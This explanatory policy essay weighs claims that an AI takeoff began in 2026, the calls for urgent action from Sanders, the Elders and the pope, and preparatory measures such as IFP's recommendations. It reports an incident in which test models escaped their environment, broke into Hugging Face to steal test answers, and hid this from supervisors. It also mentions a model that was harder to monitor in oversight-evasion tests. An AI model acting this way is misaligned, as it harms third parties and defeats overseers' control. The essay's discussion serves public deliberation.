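# If an AI takeoff has begun: public calls for urgent action and the policies they would require

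## What it means to say that an AI takeoff has begun

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, usually because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that only a few years ago, AI scientists regarded a self-improving machine as an intriguing hypothesis. In 2026, politicians, religious leaders, economists, former heads of state and AI company executives said that AI was advancing too fast for existing institutions and that governments had to act at once. They disagree about what governments should do, partly because they mean different things when they say that AI is taking off.

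### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition is about effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Compute is the computing power that AI requires. Companies use it to train models, run experiments, and perform inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that run most AI, to train a single model released in 2026, according to Axios in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Compute matters to any argument about takeoff because a company could hand all its research to software and still have to wait for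 chips to run the experiments.

Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less demanding standard, met by AI that can do roughly what a capable person can do across most intellectual work. No agreed test exists for either. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, describes it as a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Taken literally, his definition excludes a system far smarter than any person that still obeyed its operators.

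The US government now uses "super intelligence" in a different sense. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary software.

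### How AI could speed up its own development

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides that work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. The evidence that models can do the engineering is much stronger than the evidence that they have research taste.

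AI could speed up its own development. For example, a company might ask its current model to speed up the program that trains small experimental models. If the program runs twice as fast, the company can do twice as many experiments on the same chips. Some of the experiments turn up better training methods, which the company uses for its next large model. The new model is better at speeding up programs, and the company gives it the same job.

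Anthropic sets each new Claude model a task of this kind. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. Anthropic says the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Goldstein took the result to mean that Claude could run its own "operating code" 52 times faster, which is a different and much more alarming claim.

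Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor, with less and less human work. Anthropic uses the term only for the end point, when a system designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and describes the stages leading to it. Until 2023 its staff wrote all their code themselves. Then they copied snippets from chatbots. From 2025 agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, and wrote that "we are not there yet."

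When AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the overall speedup. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes this limit. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if AI does 90 percent of AI research ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the research as a whole goes about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its models produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

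Anthropic considers three futures. In the first, which it thinks unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which is where it thinks things are heading, AI does most of the research while people still choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI does those things too. A takeoff in the sense used here could happen in the second or third future, so the fact that humans still run the laboratories doesn't show that a takeoff hasn't begun.

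### The events of 2026

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely. Within weeks the count of high- and critical-severity flaws had passed ten thousand, and fixing them fast enough had become harder than finding them.

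In the July incident, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to take the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Axios reported that more than a thousand agents took part, and that they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to control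 the pace of automated AI research.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" on its own cybersecurity scale, which means it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore released it in phases, which Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared with the restricted release of Mythos. Axios noted that OpenAI had for the first time given other models a significant role in supervising the training, and that it acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether a model can evade oversight.

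Astra also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, Axios reported, and set new records on several tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability in work whose results are harder to check, and IFP warns that gains in checkable fields might not carry over to such work.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a series of computer failures that happened within a week in November. Microsoft's email and workplace services went down around the world on November 11. On November 13, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on November 16, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and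 the National Security Agency all had failures on November 17.

Many people suspected an attack. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) said the administration saw no indication of a coordinated cyberattack, state-sponsored activity or any malign actor. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the FBI's deputy director told Congress the same. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, apparently in a separate incident. AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, traced the NSA's failure to the hurried repair of flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, and AI had helped to find those flaws. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage. The episode is therefore weak evidence of AI-driven attacks, and somewhat better evidence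 that institutions struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

### Four separate claims

People who say that a takeoff has begun may be making any of four claims: that AI is already powerful enough to matter strategically, that progress is speeding up, that AI is starting to build AI, or that humans may lose control of it. None of these follows from the others, and a government that accepted only one would need different policies depending on which it accepted.

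The strategic importance of AI is the easiest to establish, since governments already act on it. Goldstein recounts that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, and that Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. AI would remain strategically important if progress stopped tomorrow, and Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities stay at their mid-2026 level. The policies needed here are security measures, which include deciding who may use the strongest models, protecting those models from theft, and repairing software. Slowing research would do nothing about models that already exist.

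Available measurements differ on whether AI progress is speeding up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that it would speed up in coming years. The rate of progress affects how soon laws need to take effect. Early in December three members of Congress published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, most of whose measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call "a very, very long wait". In that time, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about sixfold if it doubles every seven months, the figure IFP uses, or more than twentyfold if it doubles every four months, as Anthropic reports. Anyone who believes the four-month figure should want emergency powers, standing expert staff and rules that officials can revise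 quickly, whatever they think about the danger of AI.

The claim that AI is starting to build AI is about who does the work. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, which is substantial automation but need not amount to a takeoff. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks the figure shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". IFP allows that even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. More chips could also speed up progress with no change in who does the research. If AI is starting to build AI, governments need to know what AI companies are doing internally, because rules that apply when a product reaches the public come too late for a model that its maker uses privately to build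 the next one.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably notice what AI systems are doing and correct or stop them. The Hugging Face incident is the most direct evidence from 2026, and it involved no self-improvement, since people had built the models and were running the test. The failure was also limited. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off, the models were pursuing a narrow goal, and a human security team with its own AI tools shut them out. Self-improvement would make the problem harder. Present-day models occasionally act against their makers' intentions, and Anthropic fears that such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Someone worried about losing control would prioritize containment, monitoring and a tested way to halt a system. Someone who thinks that no such measures would work against a superintelligence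 has reason to oppose building one.

### The range of answers

The proposals range from preparation to prohibition. Some people want governments to prepare now by hiring experts, gathering information and strengthening defenses, without slowing development. Others want to deliberately limit how fast frontier capabilities improve, which is called pacing; the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal center limit capability growth. In between, IFP would prepare now and restrict the riskiest automated research only if it crossed a defined threshold. A pause would stop the development of more capable AI until stated conditions were met, while a ban would forbid a defined kind of AI indefinitely. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have called for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Opponents want no new restrictions. The Trump administration has said it prefers working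 with AI companies to regulating them, a position the vice president defended in September, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

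## How public figures outside the AI field argue for urgency

Many of the people who called for urgent action in 2026 had no technical training in AI. A senator, several former heads of government and the pope argued from subjects they knew, such as consumer protection, the duties of a government and the worth of a person. Economists also issued a statement, but they mainly asked governments to prepare. Only some of these arguments depend on a takeoff, so a reader who doubts that one has begun may still have to answer the rest.

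### An emergency and an unsafe product

On December 2, 2026, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" that demanded immediate action from Congress. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can legally declare one. The speech changed no law, and no vote followed it. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he will probably regain a committee chair, which would let him hold hearings.

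Sanders has no emergency powers, so his declaration is an argument about priority. He is arguing that waiting for the usual process would do more harm than the mistakes that come with haste. He pointed to the November outages, which he thought might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care, transportation and utilities. The outages are his weakest evidence, because the White House saw no sign of a coordinated attack and AI's known part in the failures was indirect. His larger fear was that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence.

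Sanders then compared AI with ordinary products (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). If a toy killed or injured children, he said, the government would investigate and require answers from the manufacturer. If a restaurant made its customers sick, any state would shut it down. Yet Congress, he argued, allows companies to develop and deploy a product that leading experts say could wipe out humanity, "without even the most basic safeguards."

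Sanders's comparison works well for harm that has already happened, but less well for extinction. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, and a legislator can fairly ask why that should bring less scrutiny than an unsafe toy. But in both of his examples the authorities step in after somebody has been hurt, which they could not do after an extinction.

Sanders wants something closer to the rule for new medicines, which a company may not sell until it has shown a regulator that they are safe and effective. That rule puts the burden of proof on the maker, but it also requires a test that a good product can pass. Drug companies can run trials on volunteers, but there is no agreed test for showing that a superintelligence would stay under control, so a similar licensing rule would amount to a ban until someone invented one.

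### A government's duty to protect its citizens

The Elders are a group of former leaders and campaigners that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. Their declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (March 27, 2026) has 16 signatories. Five are former presidents or prime ministers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. Several are AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, so the declaration doesn't come only from outside the field.

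The signatories' main premise is that "a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens." They add that AI is already doing harm, that its capabilities are growing exponentially while governance lags behind, and that governments have the power to close the gap. If all of that is true, a government that does nothing is failing in that responsibility.

The declaration rejects three common reasons for not regulating AI: that the technology moves too quickly, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. It calls all three misleading but is very short and doesn't argue the point. The claim about speed seems too strong, since a government can require companies to report incidents or admit inspectors without predicting what the next model will do. If regulation really were impossible, though, that would be reason enough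 not to attempt it. Companies' record of regulating themselves is mixed so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases because of its hacking ability, but two months earlier it had let its models escape from a test.

Competition is the hardest of the three for the Elders, because officials who cite it also appeal to the duty to protect citizens. An official who thinks China would use a lead in AI against Americans believes he is protecting them by opposing a slowdown. That duty implies that safety comes before profit, but a government can't use it to determine which of two dangers is greater.

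The harms the Elders consider most urgent are mostly present ones. They name the premature use of commercial AI in weapons, mass surveillance and discrimination, political misinformation, and the electricity and water that data centers consume. They also fear biological, chemical and nuclear catastrophes, but they do not mention superintelligence or self-improving AI. Most of the problems they name would remain even if AI capabilities stopped improving, so someone could sign the declaration without believing in a takeoff.

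Unlike Sanders, the signatories write that "AI is here to stay." They want a more inclusive global dialogue, transparency and accountability, with an essential role for the United Nations. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, made his own call for a global framework in November. Because the signatories propose no law, deadline or limit, a government could endorse everything they write and change very little. The lack of such proposals probably also made it easier for Bengio, who warns of human extinction, to sign alongside Kate Crawford, known for her work on AI's present social and environmental harms.

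### Human dignity

Pope Leo XIV argued from human dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching). Two days after his election in May 2025, he had told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the condition of workers in the industrial revolution. He said AI was bringing another such revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor.

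Catholic teaching holds that people have worth because God made them, whatever their abilities. The Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture applied this to AI in a January 2025 note, *Antiqua et Nova*. On this view, a person's worth is not reduced if a machine outperforms them at every task, but an employer or a state can still wrong people by treating their worth as if it depended on their output. People can accept much of this without sharing the religious premise, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also begins from equal dignity.

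An argument from dignity does not depend on how likely a disaster is. An army that lets software decide whom to kill arguably wrongs its victims even if the software makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The objection would still apply if AI were perfectly reliable and under full human control.

For the same reason, dignity is a better argument for restricting particular uses of AI than for slowing research. It supports urgency only with the added claim that institutions such as courts and hospitals will find it very hard to change back once they have reorganized around software. That claim seems plausible, but people can dispute it without denying anyone's dignity. Supporters of faster development can also appeal to dignity, for example on behalf of patients whom a new drug would cure.

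### Deferring to experts

Sanders told the Senate that he was "not an expert" but listened to experts, and that Congress should start doing the same. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) lists the people he cited. On the risk of extinction, they were Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. On the danger of losing control, they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta, and more than 1,000 scientists.

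A senator can't check a claim about how models behave in training, just as he can't check the design of a bridge, so he has to rely on experts. How far he should rely on them depends on whether they agree, whether their expertise covers the question, and whether they have a reason to mislead him.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Their comments, however, showed very different views of those risks. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that people rule it out as impossible. Another wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", and a third thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations. A legislator who defers to these experts should conclude that the risk deserves serious attention,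 but won't find an agreed account of how a catastrophe would happen. The survey also predates the models of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

Experts who agree about the danger may still disagree about the remedy. The scientists Sanders cited had signed the July letter in which AI company employees asked for the means to control the pace of automated research, a much smaller request than a pause, let alone a ban. Wang's warning is closer to Sanders's position. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humans controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and equally hard to imagine them controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. His warning gives a reason not to build such a superintelligence, as well as a reason to constrain self-improvement. But AI researchers have no special authority on whether a ban would hold or what it would cost, because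 those are questions of law, economics and diplomacy.

Skeptics suspect that AI executives talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and this may be true of some of them. But such warnings also invite regulation that would cost their companies money, which makes them more credible than warnings about a competitor's product would be. The suspicion is less plausible for Hinton and Bengio, who don't run AI companies.

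### "Better safe than sorry"

Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" and that AI might proceed safely. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. There is a real chance that advanced AI would escape human control and kill everyone.
2. Nobody could undo that.
3. Stopping the development of advanced AI would make it less likely.
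4. If the fears are wrong, stopping will have cost the world only some time.
5. Faced with a choice between risking an irreversible disaster and accepting a loss that people can recover from, we should accept the loss.

Expert warnings support only the first premise. The second is true by definition. Most of the serious disagreement is about the other three.

People who object that the argument leaves out the harm of delay are disputing the fourth premise. AI might cure diseases, and people will die of those diseases while they wait. As a rough calculation, suppose a pause lowers the probability of extinction by *r*, extinction would kill *L* people, and the delay leads to *C* deaths. On average, the pause saves lives overall if *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay leads to 6 million deaths. With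 8 billion people alive, a one-year pause then saves lives overall if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by more than 0.75 points, and a hundred-year ban by more than 7.5 points.

The assumption about deaths prevented is only an illustration. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which would favor caution, and every benefit of AI other than longer lives, which would favor speed. Still, it suggests that the harm from delay is a weak objection to a short pause and a much stronger one to a permanent ban. A pause delays the benefits of superintelligence, which is the fourth premise, but a ban gives them up for as long as it lasts. Sanders uses the same argument for both. His best reply is that less advanced AI could deliver many of the benefits, and he does say that AI and robotics could help humanity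 with proper oversight.

The third premise matters so much because the calculation depends on how far a pause would *reduce* the risk, and that reduction can be tiny even when the total risk is large. If one country stopped and its rivals carried on, *r* might be close to zero, or even negative if the rivals were more reckless. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent could therefore reasonably oppose a pause even if someone who puts it at 2 percent supports it.

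Another reply is that the danger is real but nobody has to act on it yet, because a dangerous AI would not appear all at once and people would have many chances to step in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the argument from "checkpoints for intervention." The July incident can be read as support for this argument, because Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models, or as evidence against it, because the models had tried to hide their cheating and a checkpoint is useless if nobody notices that a system has passed it.

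A more general objection is that "better safe than sorry" would justify restricting almost anything. People have imagined routes to global disaster from gene editing, particle colliders and radio signals to other stars. Restrictions can be dangerous too. A ban on advanced AI might leave the world less able to defend itself against an engineered disease, in which case the same principle would forbid the ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against precautionary principles generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) on the grounds that a principle forbidding every course of action that might end in disaster forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

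The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to meet such objections in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they can't accept, and the threat must be realistic. Particle colliders fail the last condition because cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. AI more plausibly meets it, since some of the people who build AI think it dangerous and models have already broken out of a test. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add to medicine.

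*Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues more modestly that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. The article responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and to a similarly dismissive *Washington Post* article. The principle seems right as a reply to them, because an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention even if it is hypothetical.

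A small chance of disaster is enough to justify investigating AI systems, monitoring them and preparing a way to stop them. A ban would impose greater burdens, so it needs better evidence that the danger is substantial and that the ban would reduce it. Precaution therefore supports less burdensome, reversible measures more than the permanent ban that Sanders wants.

### What the polls measure

Sanders also claimed public support. Giella reports that voters in November passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message." In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having AI data centers built near them, and nearly half of all Americans strongly opposed it. Both results measure opposition to data centers, which may come from concerns about noise, water use or electricity prices, or from opposition to any large project nearby. A resident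 could vote against a data center and still want AI to advance faster somewhere else. The votes may slow AI anyway, since fewer data centers mean less compute.

In a Politico poll closer to Sanders's subject, about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Giella gives no date, sample size or full wording for either poll. The wording matters here because one respondent may call a 2 percent chance of extinction moderate while another means 40 percent.

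The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organized the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 5 percent favored developing it as fast as possible. The 64 percent includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe and controllable, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban. The institute has an interest in the result, but the gap between 64 and 5 percent is too wide to be explained by a slight change of wording.

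The polls are good evidence that many Americans are worried and that few want a race. They are much weaker evidence of how many would still support a pause after hearing about its possible downsides, or would change their vote over it.

### What extinction warnings do to their audience

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

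Sanders talks about jobs, privacy and extinction. In one study, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, so a politician who wants to move voters may do better with jobs and privacy than with extinction.

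Reading a headline in a survey is much weaker exposure than months of speeches and news coverage, so the experiments can't rule out a slower effect. They also provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A voter can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, but a Senate committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the month to extinction can't use it to examine discrimination. The review cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The distraction argument is therefore weak when applied to the public, but whether it holds for governments is still unsettled.

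### Whether repeated alarms lose credibility

People who hear many warnings and see no disaster may stop listening. How much they should discount the next warning depends on what the earlier ones predicted. According to Gioino, Sanders's office reported in October 2025 that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. Employment figures will eventually provide evidence for or against that claim. But nothing survivors observe can disprove a warning that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and for the same reason, people who issue such warnings can't build a record of being right.

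Comparing past forecasts of AI's capabilities with what happened helps assess the premise that AI is advancing too fast for institutions. Todd (2026) made this comparison over 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts came closer but also underestimated AI's progress. So did Todd, who predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September.

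Company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This helps explain the apparently contrary record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. Of the five predictions it had settled by August, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code by then. All three men are on Sanders's list of experts.

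Five forecasts are a tiny sample, and a site that collects the loudest predictions will tend to include the boldest ones. The misses also differ in size. Hinton's date for the radiologists was 2021, and hospitals still employ them. Amodei's prediction looks more like bad timing, at least at Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80 percent of new code by May 2026. An error of several months matters much less to a legislature whose draft law would take 18 months to come into force than it does to an investor.

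Todd's results give legislators a reason to take AI experts seriously about how fast AI will progress, and to be wary of anyone who assumes these experts always exaggerate. But Todd scored only predictions about what AI would be able to do and how much money it would make, and an expert who was right about both could still be wrong about whether humans will lose control.

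## The view that governments should prepare without slowing development

People who want governments to prepare for a takeoff without slowing AI down argue that much of the work, such as stockpiling medical supplies and modernizing unemployment insurance, would be worth doing even if AI stopped improving. A government can therefore begin before anyone settles whether a takeoff is coming. Some of the work also takes years, so a government that waits for proof may not finish in time.

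### Reif's three proposals

L. Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer and former president of MIT, argued for this kind of preparation three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026), published in The Boston Globe on April 28, he called the news "a fire bell in the night" and said it settled the debate over whether transformative AI had arrived. He rejected both panic and inaction, and he didn't ask companies to improve their models more slowly.

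Reif's most urgent request is that the United States and China discuss the dangers they share and agree on red lines, meaning uses of AI that both rule out. He thinks Beijing would take part because it wants to look like a responsible power and probably worries that AI could destabilize Chinese society. He writes only that he hopes Washington would take part. The opportunity may be brief, because if China pulled ahead first, its leaders might prefer to set the terms alone. The G20 countries, and perhaps the whole United Nations, could join later. By August the Trump administration had planned a dialogue with China on AI risk for September.

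Because the two governments don't trust each other, Reif also wants academic and industry experts from both countries to meet informally. They could work out technical recommendations and build relationships that diplomats could use later. Some of these exchanges already happen, and he wants the US to support them and make them part of its national strategy.

At home, a panel from industry, research laboratories and universities would have about three months to advise Congress on how the country can protect its economy, military and society while still leading in AI. The people involved in all three efforts would meet again at least once a year. That seems too infrequent if AI is advancing as fast as Reif thinks. IFP estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, which would make it about five times greater after a year.

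Reif expected critics to say that the risks were overstated. He replied that this misses the point, because whatever Mythos can or cannot do, later versions will do that and much more. This is a good reason to prepare early, and to plan for the systems expected in the coming years rather than only for today's.

But the reply doesn't support Reif's claim that transformative AI has arrived. If today's abilities hardly matter, Mythos can't have settled the debate, and finding security flaws falls well short of changing society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The reply also has no date in it, so someone could have said the same of GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. An emergency program that year would have been several years early. To show that governments must act this year, Reif needs evidence of how soon the more dangerous models will come. Some has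 emerged since April, as OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating in September. Present abilities do matter, though, for deciding what to do first. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so software was a sensible place to start.

### Which preparations cannot wait

A skeptic might accept Reif's forecast and still prefer to wait, since more capable AI should be better at solving the problems that AI creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, partly agree. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, and think some work should wait for more capable AI. For example, if AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, searching for drug candidates by hand today adds little.

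Waiting for more capable AI to solve a problem fails when the problem arrives first. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country. More capable AI would come too late to help, because the same group would control it.

Waiting also fails when the work is slow. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials serve fixed terms, so those in office when a takeoff begins may have won their positions years earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants who handle sensitive matters in the US and UK can't easily use the best models. Governments could change their procurement and confidentiality rules and train staff now, so that officials have some experience with AI advice before they depend on it. Early rules can also last a long time. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and the norms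 countries are now setting for autonomous weapons may also last.

Their most original argument is that rivals will sign some agreements only while they don't know who will win. Suppose the US has an 80 percent chance of ending up in control of everything that superintelligence makes possible, and China has a 20 percent chance. They could gamble or agree in advance to divide it 80 to 20. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a country places on a share *x*, with *u*(0) = 0. If each additional bit of power and wealth matters less than the last, *u*(0.8) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(1), so the US prefers the agreement. China prefers it too, because *u*(0.2) is greater than 0.2 × *u*(1), but once either country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign.

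The argument works only if both countries roughly agree on each one's chance of winning. If each thinks its own chance is 80 percent, there may be no division that both would accept. Each must also believe that the other would keep its promise after winning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard. Their argument about slow work is more useful to a government, because it doesn't require trusting a rival.

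Supporters of this view also argue that much preparation costs little if no takeoff comes, and compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. Whether that comparison holds depends on how much the preparation costs. Let *p* be the probability of a takeoff, *B* the benefit of a measure if one comes, *b* its benefit if none does, and *c* its cost. The measure is worth taking if *p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *c*. If *b* exceeds *c*, and the measure is worth even more during a takeoff, a government should take it however likely it thinks a takeoff is.

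### Low-regret measures

IFP went looking for measures of this kind. Its August 2026 report contains 23 recommendations, each meant to meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
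4. It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP also fears that if serious harm occurred, voters would demand action and unprepared governments might respond with something crude, such as a broad ban on new data centers.

IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish much more about how far AI has automated their research, including how often people review the AI's work. It wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage risks and how they intend their models to behave, to report incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. According to IFP, neither of the existing state laws, in California and New York, would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into other companies' systems in July. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that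 month, would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. Incident reporting meets the third criterion, since other companies need to know about a break-in whether or not AI is about to improve itself.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing AI models. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested between $50 million and $100 million. IFP cares even more about the center's independence and access, so it wants CAISI to report directly to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and to place its own staff inside AI companies.

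CAISI's funding could be justified even if the center were useful only in a takeoff. If a takeoff had only a 5 percent chance of starting in a given year, that year's $84 million would still be worth spending if the center's work reduced the damage from a takeoff by more than $1.68 billion. It is harder to tell whether officials who work inside AI companies would stay independent of them.

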